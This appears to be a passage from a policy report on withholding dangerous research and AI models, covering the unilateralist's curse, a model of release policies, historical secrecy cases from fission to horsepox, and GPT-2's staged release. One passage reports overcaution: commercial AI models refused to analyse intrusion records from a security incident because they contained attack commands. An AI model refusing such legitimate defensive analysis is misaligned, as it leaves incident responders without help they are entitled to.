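This happens even if the groups have no bias towards publishing. Their estimates of a result's value may be accurate on average, but the highest estimate leads to publication, and it tends to be too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the person who most overestimates an item's value usually wins and pays too much. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few "could do little harm", released a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

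The 41 per cent figure is correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release stays at 10 per cent. Real groups read the same literature and share some assumptions, so their chance probably lies between the two figures.

The formula also assumes that each group follows its own judgement. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers people who also think about what the others believe. Someone's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others must all have judged the paper harmful, which suggests that the person who favours it is mistaken. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, their silence is no longer evidence of what they think of the paper, so each person has a reason to trust their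 own judgement again. In the stable solution, people who favour publication publish only some of the time.

In the post's example, 15 people each judge papers with 75 per cent accuracy. If good and harmful papers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each person who thinks a paper is good should publish it about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper then appears 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their own judgement, but a good paper fails to appear 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time whether the paper is good or harmful, so consulting the other groups works much better than reasoning carefully alone.

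### Conformity and the most cautious group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people should become less willing to act alone, just enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

The groups can share their data and reasoning before they decide. This may resolve the disagreement, but discussing a hazardous result with more people can spread it. Some groups may also not know that the others exist.

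Each group can instead correct its own estimate. In one version of the model, a single decision-maker should publish whenever it estimates the value of publishing to be above zero, but if there are four, each should publish only if its estimate is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. The groups don't need to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others there are, and few people could do the calculation for a real decision.

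The groups can also keep their own opinions but follow an existing law, accept the result of a vote, or publish only if they think most of the others would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because nobody would get their way just by being the most optimistic. If the five groups in the earlier example decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 per cent to below 1 per cent.

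It is not obvious who should vote. Some groups could have produced the result but decided years ago that the research was too dangerous to pursue. Leaving them out biases the vote towards release, because the remaining voters are the ones who thought the research worthwhile. The decision also affects people who could never have produced the result, and they may have a moral claim to vote. A group that intends to publish whatever the outcome would influence what the others do without giving up anything itself.

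Deferring to the most cautious group creates the opposite problem. Suppose that release would do more good than harm, and that each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any of them can veto release, the same formula gives a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote protects against both releasing harmful work and blocking good work.

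But a majority can be wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now consider progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, but a vote among his colleagues with access to them would presumably have kept them secret. Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that fear of punishment, loyalty and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so another principle against it would mainly slow progress. He accepts that caution is warranted in fields such as weapons technology, but thinks the harms there are so well understood that well-meaning individuals rarely cause them.

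Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember when defiance succeeded and forget when it failed. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, but may do more harm now that science rewards originality. Commenters on Hornbein's post added that recent technologies let one person cause irreversible damage, and that Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges of the common good because many had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed.

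Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for development despite signs of possible side effects, because later trials are meant to detect them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where there may be no later check. Publishing a dangerous method belongs with these, since no one reviews the paper again before an attacker can read it.

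### How quickly each side finds a substitute

If attackers can find a substitute sooner than defenders, a restriction may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026) models this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* for a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model and must decide how to release it. The paper is a preprint, and its numerical inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

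Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and some have few resources. Opportunistic attackers would misuse the model only if it were easy to get.

Under a restriction, each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Within one year, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of obtaining a substitute and the defenders 50 per cent. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, adversaries who could steal a model at a rate of 0.35 or use a rival's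 release, expected at a rate of 0.60, would have a total rate of 0.95.

Commey then calculates how long each group can expect to have the capability while the restriction lasts, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, this is

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

At a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. This value rises with λ, the rate at which a side finds substitutes, so the restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The advantage comes from routes that only adversaries can use, such as theft. If the only substitutes were public releases that everyone could use at once, the two rates would be equal and neither side would gain.

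Releasing the model adds most to the people who would otherwise have waited longest. If the model gives a group a capability of *q*, releasing it adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to the group's expected capability after *t* years, because e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. With the starting rates, and if the model is equally useful to both sides, release adds 0.50*q* to defenders after one year and 0.39*q* to sophisticated adversaries. But if the adversaries' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries after one year. Adversaries can also gain more despite finding substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full *q* because they have almost no other way to get the capability.

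A restriction can therefore favour sophisticated adversaries and still be worth keeping. Release would reduce their advantage over defenders, but it would also give the capability to many people who had no other way to get it.

### The threshold for release

In a simplified version of the model, where harm and protection are proportional to capability, Commey derives how fast adversaries must find substitutes before release is better than controlled access. Suppose that giving the model to sophisticated adversaries who would never have found a substitute causes a harm of 10, and that all the other effects of release are together worth 5. If the adversaries have no substitute, release is therefore 5 worse than controlled access. The sooner they would have found one, the less of the harm is due to the release. Let θ be the initial shortfall divided by the harm, here 5/10. Release is better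 when the adversaries' rate exceeds

ρθ / (1 − θ)

With a discount rate of 0.35, this threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If the other effects of release are worth only 3, the threshold rises to 0.82 a year, or an average wait of about 1.2 years.

There may be no threshold. If release enables so many opportunistic attackers that its net effect is negative even without counting sophisticated adversaries, controlled access is better however quickly those adversaries find substitutes. If the net effect without them is worth more than 10, release is better even when sophisticated adversaries have no other route. At the extreme, a state already has an equivalent model, and withholding this one takes nothing from it. The laboratory then has to justify the restriction by the other misuse and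 lasting harm it prevents, weighed against what defenders lose.

### When a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives the chosen defenders a useful head start only if they put a working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they complete this work at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

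[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to deploy (a rate of 0.5 a year) and adversaries take an average of three months to find a substitute (a rate of 4 a year). A one-year window then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and even an endless window would barely improve on that. If defenders deployed eight times as fast, the one-year window would succeed half the time. With Commey's starting values, a deployment rate of 2.5 and a substitution rate of 0.95, it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

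The length of a window is therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone. Commey recommends tying the release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. The formula describes a single typical deployment and leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders and protections that fail, both of which would reduce the chance of success. It also does not measure how many people the protection covers. A window may succeed for a few large companies and leave small hospitals exposed when the model becomes public.

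### Comparing four release policies

Commey's full model compares four policies and allows harm to grow more than proportionally as adversaries gain on defenders. In the model, sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights. Safeguards can still be worthwhile if they deter opportunistic attackers without hindering defenders too much. The starting assumptions are that safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13 per cent.

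Commey calculated which policy was best under 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the loss from irreversible release.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Share of settings where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Chosen defenders at once, everyone else later | 31.3% |
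| Controlled access | Approved users, through the developer | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Each share is the proportion of the settings Commey chose to test at which a policy was best, not the probability that the policy is right. Open release with safeguards, for example, was best at 43.6 per cent of them. The shares change greatly with the ranges of the inputs. Controlled access was best at 7.7 per cent of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges, and at 32.3 per cent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. All 2,048 settings in the table also assume that open release brings larger general benefits than controlled access, which someone who doubts those benefits would not accept.

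The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access's share of settings fell from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries' substitution to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. Someone who argues for release only because states will get the capability anyway therefore overlooks opportunistic misusers, who may matter more.

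Commey treats the substitution rates as fixed, but they depend partly on what other laboratories do. If those laboratories adopt the same restriction, fewer substitutes appear, so both rates fall. This is one reason to consider a rule for the whole field, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend.

Nobody has measured the rates for a real model, or the time that defenders need to turn access into working protection. We also don't know how many attackers would gain the capability only through a public release, or how often controlled access obstructs legitimate defenders. Commey describes one such obstruction. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems, and commercial models refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. A single incident does not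 show how common such refusals are or how long they delay defenders.

The available model comparisons do not give the missing rates either. The UK AI Security Institute, which Commey cites, estimates that leading open models match the cyber performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. An adversary might steal a closed model sooner than that, or take much longer to turn a downloaded one into a working attack.

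## What happened when physicists, cryptographers and biologists withheld results

Scientists in other fields have withheld results, or tried to, since at least 1939. Their experience gives some evidence of how long a restriction lasts and whom it delays. In each case, it helps to ask what people knew about the danger at the time, what they withheld, whether the restriction held, and what became known later.

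### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

In January 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had been thinking for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. He had assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Fission could sustain such a reaction if each split released enough neutrons, but nobody yet knew whether it did.

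In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, and suggested keeping such results out of the journals. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to hold back a paper. In March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. When Szilard's circle proposed a joint delay, Joliot replied that this was reasonable but too late, because the American press already had news of similar work. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Americans published their own results. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group's refusal was enough to end the attempt to delay publication.

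The possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery of fission. Szilard wanted to hide the evidence about whether a bomb would work.

A second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, and authors agreed to postpone those that might help Germany. The arrangement was voluntary. The journals printed the postponed papers after the war, including one submitted in 1941 that reported the discovery of plutonium.

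One withheld measurement may have greatly delayed the German nuclear project. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941, apparently using an impure sample, and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies repeatedly attacked. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the project, which had other problems, but a published American figure would have given Bothe a reason to check his own.

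A careful reader could also notice the halt. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by a computer scientist at Columbia, says the missing papers convinced the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov that the Americans and British were working on a bomb. Flyorov said so in a 1942 letter to Stalin, and the post calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to proceed. This would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

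Other evidence makes Flyorov's letter look less decisive. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov had already urged military use of atomic energy, citing recent papers published mostly abroad. A later RAND Corporation study, summarised in Time, found that Soviet and American atomic work began at about the same time. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after his own scientists pressed him and he received intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. The silence was therefore one warning among several, and the open papers of 1939 and 1940 had probably done as much to interest Soviet physicists in a bomb.

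Public condemnation of a weapon can also draw attention to it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that such weapons were useful and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

### Academic cryptography, 1977 to 1982

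Until the 1970s, governments did most of the research in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that others can tap. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. The evidence for this danger was classified, so outsiders could not check it.

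In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that speakers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, and the government took no action. In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices, one of them a university professor. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

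The NSA then called for a dialogue, and the American Council on Education formed a study group. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers could submit papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not demand them. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* judges that the scheme failed to stop or even slow research. A National Academy of Sciences panel examined scientific secrecy more broadly and, in 1982, favoured openness for most university research.

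Open publication prevailed partly because the agency had little legal power over academics, some of whom worked abroad. The research also proved valuable for defence. For example, cryptographic authentication eliminated an attack used in the 1990s, in which criminals copied the identities of mobile phones so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls. According to the blog post, the NSA "won by losing", because civilian cryptography helped it to protect the country. The post concedes that the agency's intelligence gathering may have suffered. Only people with access to classified records could say by how much, so the public can see the benefits of openness in this case far better than the harms.

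Britain had already kept the same discovery secret. James Ellis at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ did not reveal this work until 1997, but researchers at MIT rediscovered the method in 1977, which made the secrecy largely useless after about four years. Ellis later told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did", which suggests that secrecy also left fewer people to develop the idea.

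The blog post's author had once withheld a paper too. In about 1990 he discovered a way to corrupt the system that translates website names into network addresses, and he shared the paper only with trusted colleagues and CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to computer attacks. Attackers eventually used the method, whether through a leak, a theft or rediscovery, and he then published the paper. Sharing it privately had given defenders a head start, but they had no working protection in place when the attack arrived. He concluded that the delay had mainly hindered the development of countermeasures.

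### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

The Australian mousepox paper of 2001 caused alarm because mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of those it infected. If the change it described also worked in smallpox, the altered virus might defeat the vaccine. The researchers withheld nothing. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought publication safer, because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics replied that the information could only endanger people. Other researchers at the same institution said the result was predictable and the experiment unnecessary. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine might not be enough.

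Everyone knew how dangerous the 1918 influenza virus was, since it had killed at least 50 million people. The US biosecurity board nevertheless supported publication of its reconstruction in 2005, and *Science* published the paper in full. Withholding the paper would not have kept the genetic sequence secret, because much of the sequence was already public and *Nature* published the rest the same week. A partial descendant of the 1918 virus caused a pandemic in 2009, and experiments later showed that vaccinating mice against the 2009 virus also protected them from the 1918 virus. An attack with the 1918 virus might therefore do less harm than people feared in 2005, though nobody had established this when the board voted.

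### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each made a virus derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza. *Science* was considering Fouchier's paper and *Nature* Kawaoka's. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that Fouchier announced his result at a conference before publication and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

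Nobody knew whether either virus would spread between people, or how deadly it would be. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over how deadly even natural H5N1 was. By January 2012 it had killed 340 of 577 people with confirmed infections, or 59 per cent. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high because doctors counted only severe cases. If they had missed nine in ten infections, the true rate would have been 5.9 per cent, still more than twice the 2.5 per cent usually given for the 1918 pandemic. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, and a colleague replied that antibody surveys supported a rate between 30 and 80 per cent.

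The board reviewed both papers in late 2011. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously against full publication, mainly because the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. Members later explained in a joint comment, quoted in Grant's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*, that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". They wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and urged the government to create a secure way of sharing those details with researchers who needed them.

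Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the details only with people who needed them. Fouchier's list of those people included more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, and he doubted that more than ten people could keep a secret. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) describes another obstacle, which a World Health Organization panel identified in February 2012. Under an international agreement, countries that supply influenza samples expect to share the benefits of the research. If the United States restricted the results, some of those countries might stop sending samples. The panel recommended full publication.

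In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Gottron and Shea report that the board cited new information in the revised papers, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the results posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board also considered the effects on pandemic preparation, influenza research and international relations, but did not say how much weight it gave each. Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained that the review process was flawed.

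Some of the new information made the viruses look less dangerous. Kawaoka's virus had not killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal influenza and caused milder disease, and ferrets that had previously caught seasonal influenza were immune to it. Fouchier had given a very different impression of his virus at the conference.

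*Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The restriction delayed the papers by about six months, and neither was redacted. Both journals had waited voluntarily, but the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's paper. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors said that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to chosen readers.

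The delay fits the argument for option value, because what people learned during it changed the decision. But the original papers could have included much of this information, and outsiders could not examine the classified part. It is also unclear how much the published details helped defenders. Each of Fouchier's mutations had already appeared separately in natural viruses, so health officials could look for viruses that combined them. Some experts replied that surveillance was too weak for such a list to be useful, and that officials who concentrated on it might miss other dangerous changes. Kawaoka himself recommended looking for dangerous traits instead of particular mutations. Lewis and colleagues considered the dispute largely unresolved six years later.

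### The botulinum sequence, 2013 to 2015

The California team had a more specific reason for caution than the H5N1 board, because its tests suggested that no antitoxin worked against the new strain. The journal agreed to print the papers but withhold the sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin.

The restriction held for about two years. Lewis and colleagues point out that fewer laboratories could study the toxin or work on a treatment during that time. The team eventually shared the strain with other laboratories, which found that existing antitoxins did work and that the sequence was less unusual than the team had claimed. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including two of the discoverers, called the toxin "BoNT/HA", a hybrid of types, instead of the wholly new type H.

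The discoverers who claimed the danger also controlled the material that others needed to test it. Paul Keim, the biosecurity board's acting chairman during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in a commentary on the new findings that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Withholding a result for safety can also give a researcher a lead over rivals, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason matters more. If the journal had required independent tests by a set date, it could have reduced suspicion about motives and perhaps shortened the delay.

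Lewis and colleagues think the case probably favoured at least limited disclosure. Even state weapons programmes had found it hard to spread toxins widely, so the worst outcome was more likely to be a terrorist attack than a global catastrophe. They would set a higher bar for disclosing a result like the mousepox one, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

### Horsepox, 2018

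David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that made horsepox virus, which was thought to be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. An American drug company paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The team took about six months and spent about $100,000.

Horsepox is not known to cause disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Critics feared that the published procedure would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans had told a WHO committee about the result in 2016, and the press reported it in 2017, so people knew the synthesis was possible before any journal printed the details. Two journals turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. A journal's refusal stops publication only if every other journal also refuses.

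No misuse of the horsepox paper is publicly known. Other researchers had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so the general idea was not new, although the horsepox virus is far larger.

| Case | Danger known at the time | What people withheld | Did the restriction hold? | What later came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940–46 | A bomb was possible, but perhaps impractical | Reactor measurements, the discovery of plutonium | Yes in journals, but Soviet spies obtained secrets | Flyorov noticed the gap, and Bothe misjudged graphite |
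| Cryptography, 1977–82 | Foreign codes might become unbreakable (evidence classified) | Very little | No | Civilian cryptography also protected the public |
| Mousepox, 2001 | The change might defeat the smallpox vaccine | Nothing | No restriction | The paper encouraged work on smallpox drugs |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | The virus had killed at least 50 million people | Nothing | No restriction | A 2009 vaccine protected mice |
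| H5N1, 2011–12 | High death rate in confirmed cases, unknown spread between people | Both papers, for about six months | The delay held, but redaction never happened | The viruses were milder in ferrets than first reports suggested |
| Botulinum, 2013–15 | No known antitoxin | The genetic sequence | Yes, for about two years | Existing antitoxins worked |
| Horsepox, 2018 | The method might help someone recreate smallpox | Nothing, though two journals declined the paper | No | No publicly known misuse |

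### US policy after the H5N1 dispute

After the H5N1 dispute, US policy focused on funding decisions, which come long before anyone writes a paper. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes rules from 2013 that required high-level review of certain H5N1 projects. The government could fund such a project only if the virus could plausibly arise in nature and the researchers expected to share their results broadly, so a project whose results would have to stay secret was a poor candidate for funding.

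The July 2026 U.S. government policy replaced the 2024 version of these rules. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, reads it as covering experiments like those on H5N1 and the 1918 virus (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The horsepox project also recreated an apparently extinct virus, but a private company funded it in Canada, so a ban on U.S. federal funding would not by itself have stopped it.

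Research that only might produce one of the outcomes needs review by an independent body, which should normally report within 90 days. "Might" covers outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not set a numerical threshold. The likelihood is that of the experiment producing the outcome, not of anyone misusing it.

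Unclear wording matters more when mistakes carry heavy penalties. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research, its leader must stop the work at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. This could create a chilling effect, although the policy is too recent for anyone to have measured one.

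The policy contains little about finished papers. It includes information hazards among the possible harms to society, and a project's safety plan may require researchers to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript.

### Tacit knowledge

Withholding a document protects people only if the document would have helped an attacker. Some scholars doubt that documents help much without tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, a recipe may say to knead dough until it feels right, but a beginner does not know how that feels.

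The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that missing skills and poor organisation have held back biological weapons programmes more than missing information. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but one of its plants, given written instructions for producing a weapon developed elsewhere, still needed years of further work and help from experienced staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secrecy can weaken a weapons programme by preventing staff from learning from one another.

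Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. Soviet scientists had detailed information about the American bomb from spies, but took about four years after the war to test their own.

Publishing a paper may help most would-be attackers less than critics of publication fear. Fouchier said that repeating his work would require a specialist team and sophisticated facilities, and that terrorists had much easier options. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gottron and Shea agreed that anyone repeating the experiments would need additional technical knowledge and skill.

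The argument is weaker for attackers who already have the skills. A state laboratory, or a scientist who has left one, may lack only the result in the paper. Techniques also become easier as companies sell equipment and services that replace manual skill, so the failures of the early 1990s may not predict what would happen today. Aum's failures also had other causes, including its use of a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, a mistake that better information might have prevented.

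The importance of tacit knowledge also helps identify the most hazardous documents. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be practical skill rather than an experimental result. Information that can substitute for something attackers lack is especially hazardous. A detailed training guide that lets beginners do what once took years of practice could therefore be more dangerous than a striking discovery that only a few experts can use.

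### What case histories cannot show

The known cases are an unusual sample. Most are known because somebody objected in public or the secret came out, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls even the H5N1 dispute "exceptional". If a team withholds a result, tells nobody and is never contradicted, historians have no record to find. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published, but nobody knows how many such cases there were.

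In 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher, against it. They kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers published it in about 1990, after the secret had held for some 16 years, four times as long as Cocks's method. One of the designers disclosed IBM's earlier knowledge in 1994. If he had said nothing, outsiders would probably have counted this as an ordinary academic discovery. Because successes like this can go unnoticed, the familiar failures may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

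The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that publication was safe. The 1918 influenza paper has been public for about 21 years, the H5N1 papers for 14 and the horsepox paper for 8, a total of 43 years if the two H5N1 papers count as one. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of them. But if each had carried a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack every year, the chance of seeing no attack would still be 0.99⁴³, or 65 per cent. With an annual risk of 5 per cent, it would be 11 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 per cent a year from none, and that difference matters greatly when an attack could cause a pandemic.

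The absence of an attack doesn't show that a restriction worked. Nobody attacked anyone with the new botulinum toxin while its sequence was secret, but there might have been no attack even if the journal had printed the sequence in 2013. To learn how long secrecy delays rediscovery, researchers would need a record of withheld results that includes the cases where nothing happened. Laboratories could start such a record by publishing a dated cryptographic commitment for each result they withhold and opening it once the danger has passed.

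## AI models withheld or released in stages, from GPT-2 to 2026

AI developers have usually announced that they were withholding a model, and some have published what they observed while they waited. Their decisions are therefore better documented than most decisions to keep physics or cryptography research secret, although much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could turn a few opening sentences into a page of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version, the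 training code and the training data.

OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. It set no release date and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release.

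| Released in 2019 | Size (parameters) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's text. OpenAI released the largest version on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

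During the delay, four outside research groups studied the larger versions. In one Cornell test, 72 per cent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so unselected text would probably have been judged credible less often. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

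OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. To see why, suppose that 10 articles in 1,000 are synthetic and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. It would flag 9 or 10 synthetic articles and about 50 genuine ones, so more than four in five flagged articles would be genuine.

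OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found people talking about misuse, but no working code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to media coverage of the GPT-2 announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's warning created an attention hazard.

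This kind of monitoring can reveal the plans of people who discuss them publicly, but little about states and sophisticated criminals, whom Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups.

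By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore probably withheld little from anyone able to use those larger models.

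A staged release also fails if someone leaks what the developer is still withholding. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger

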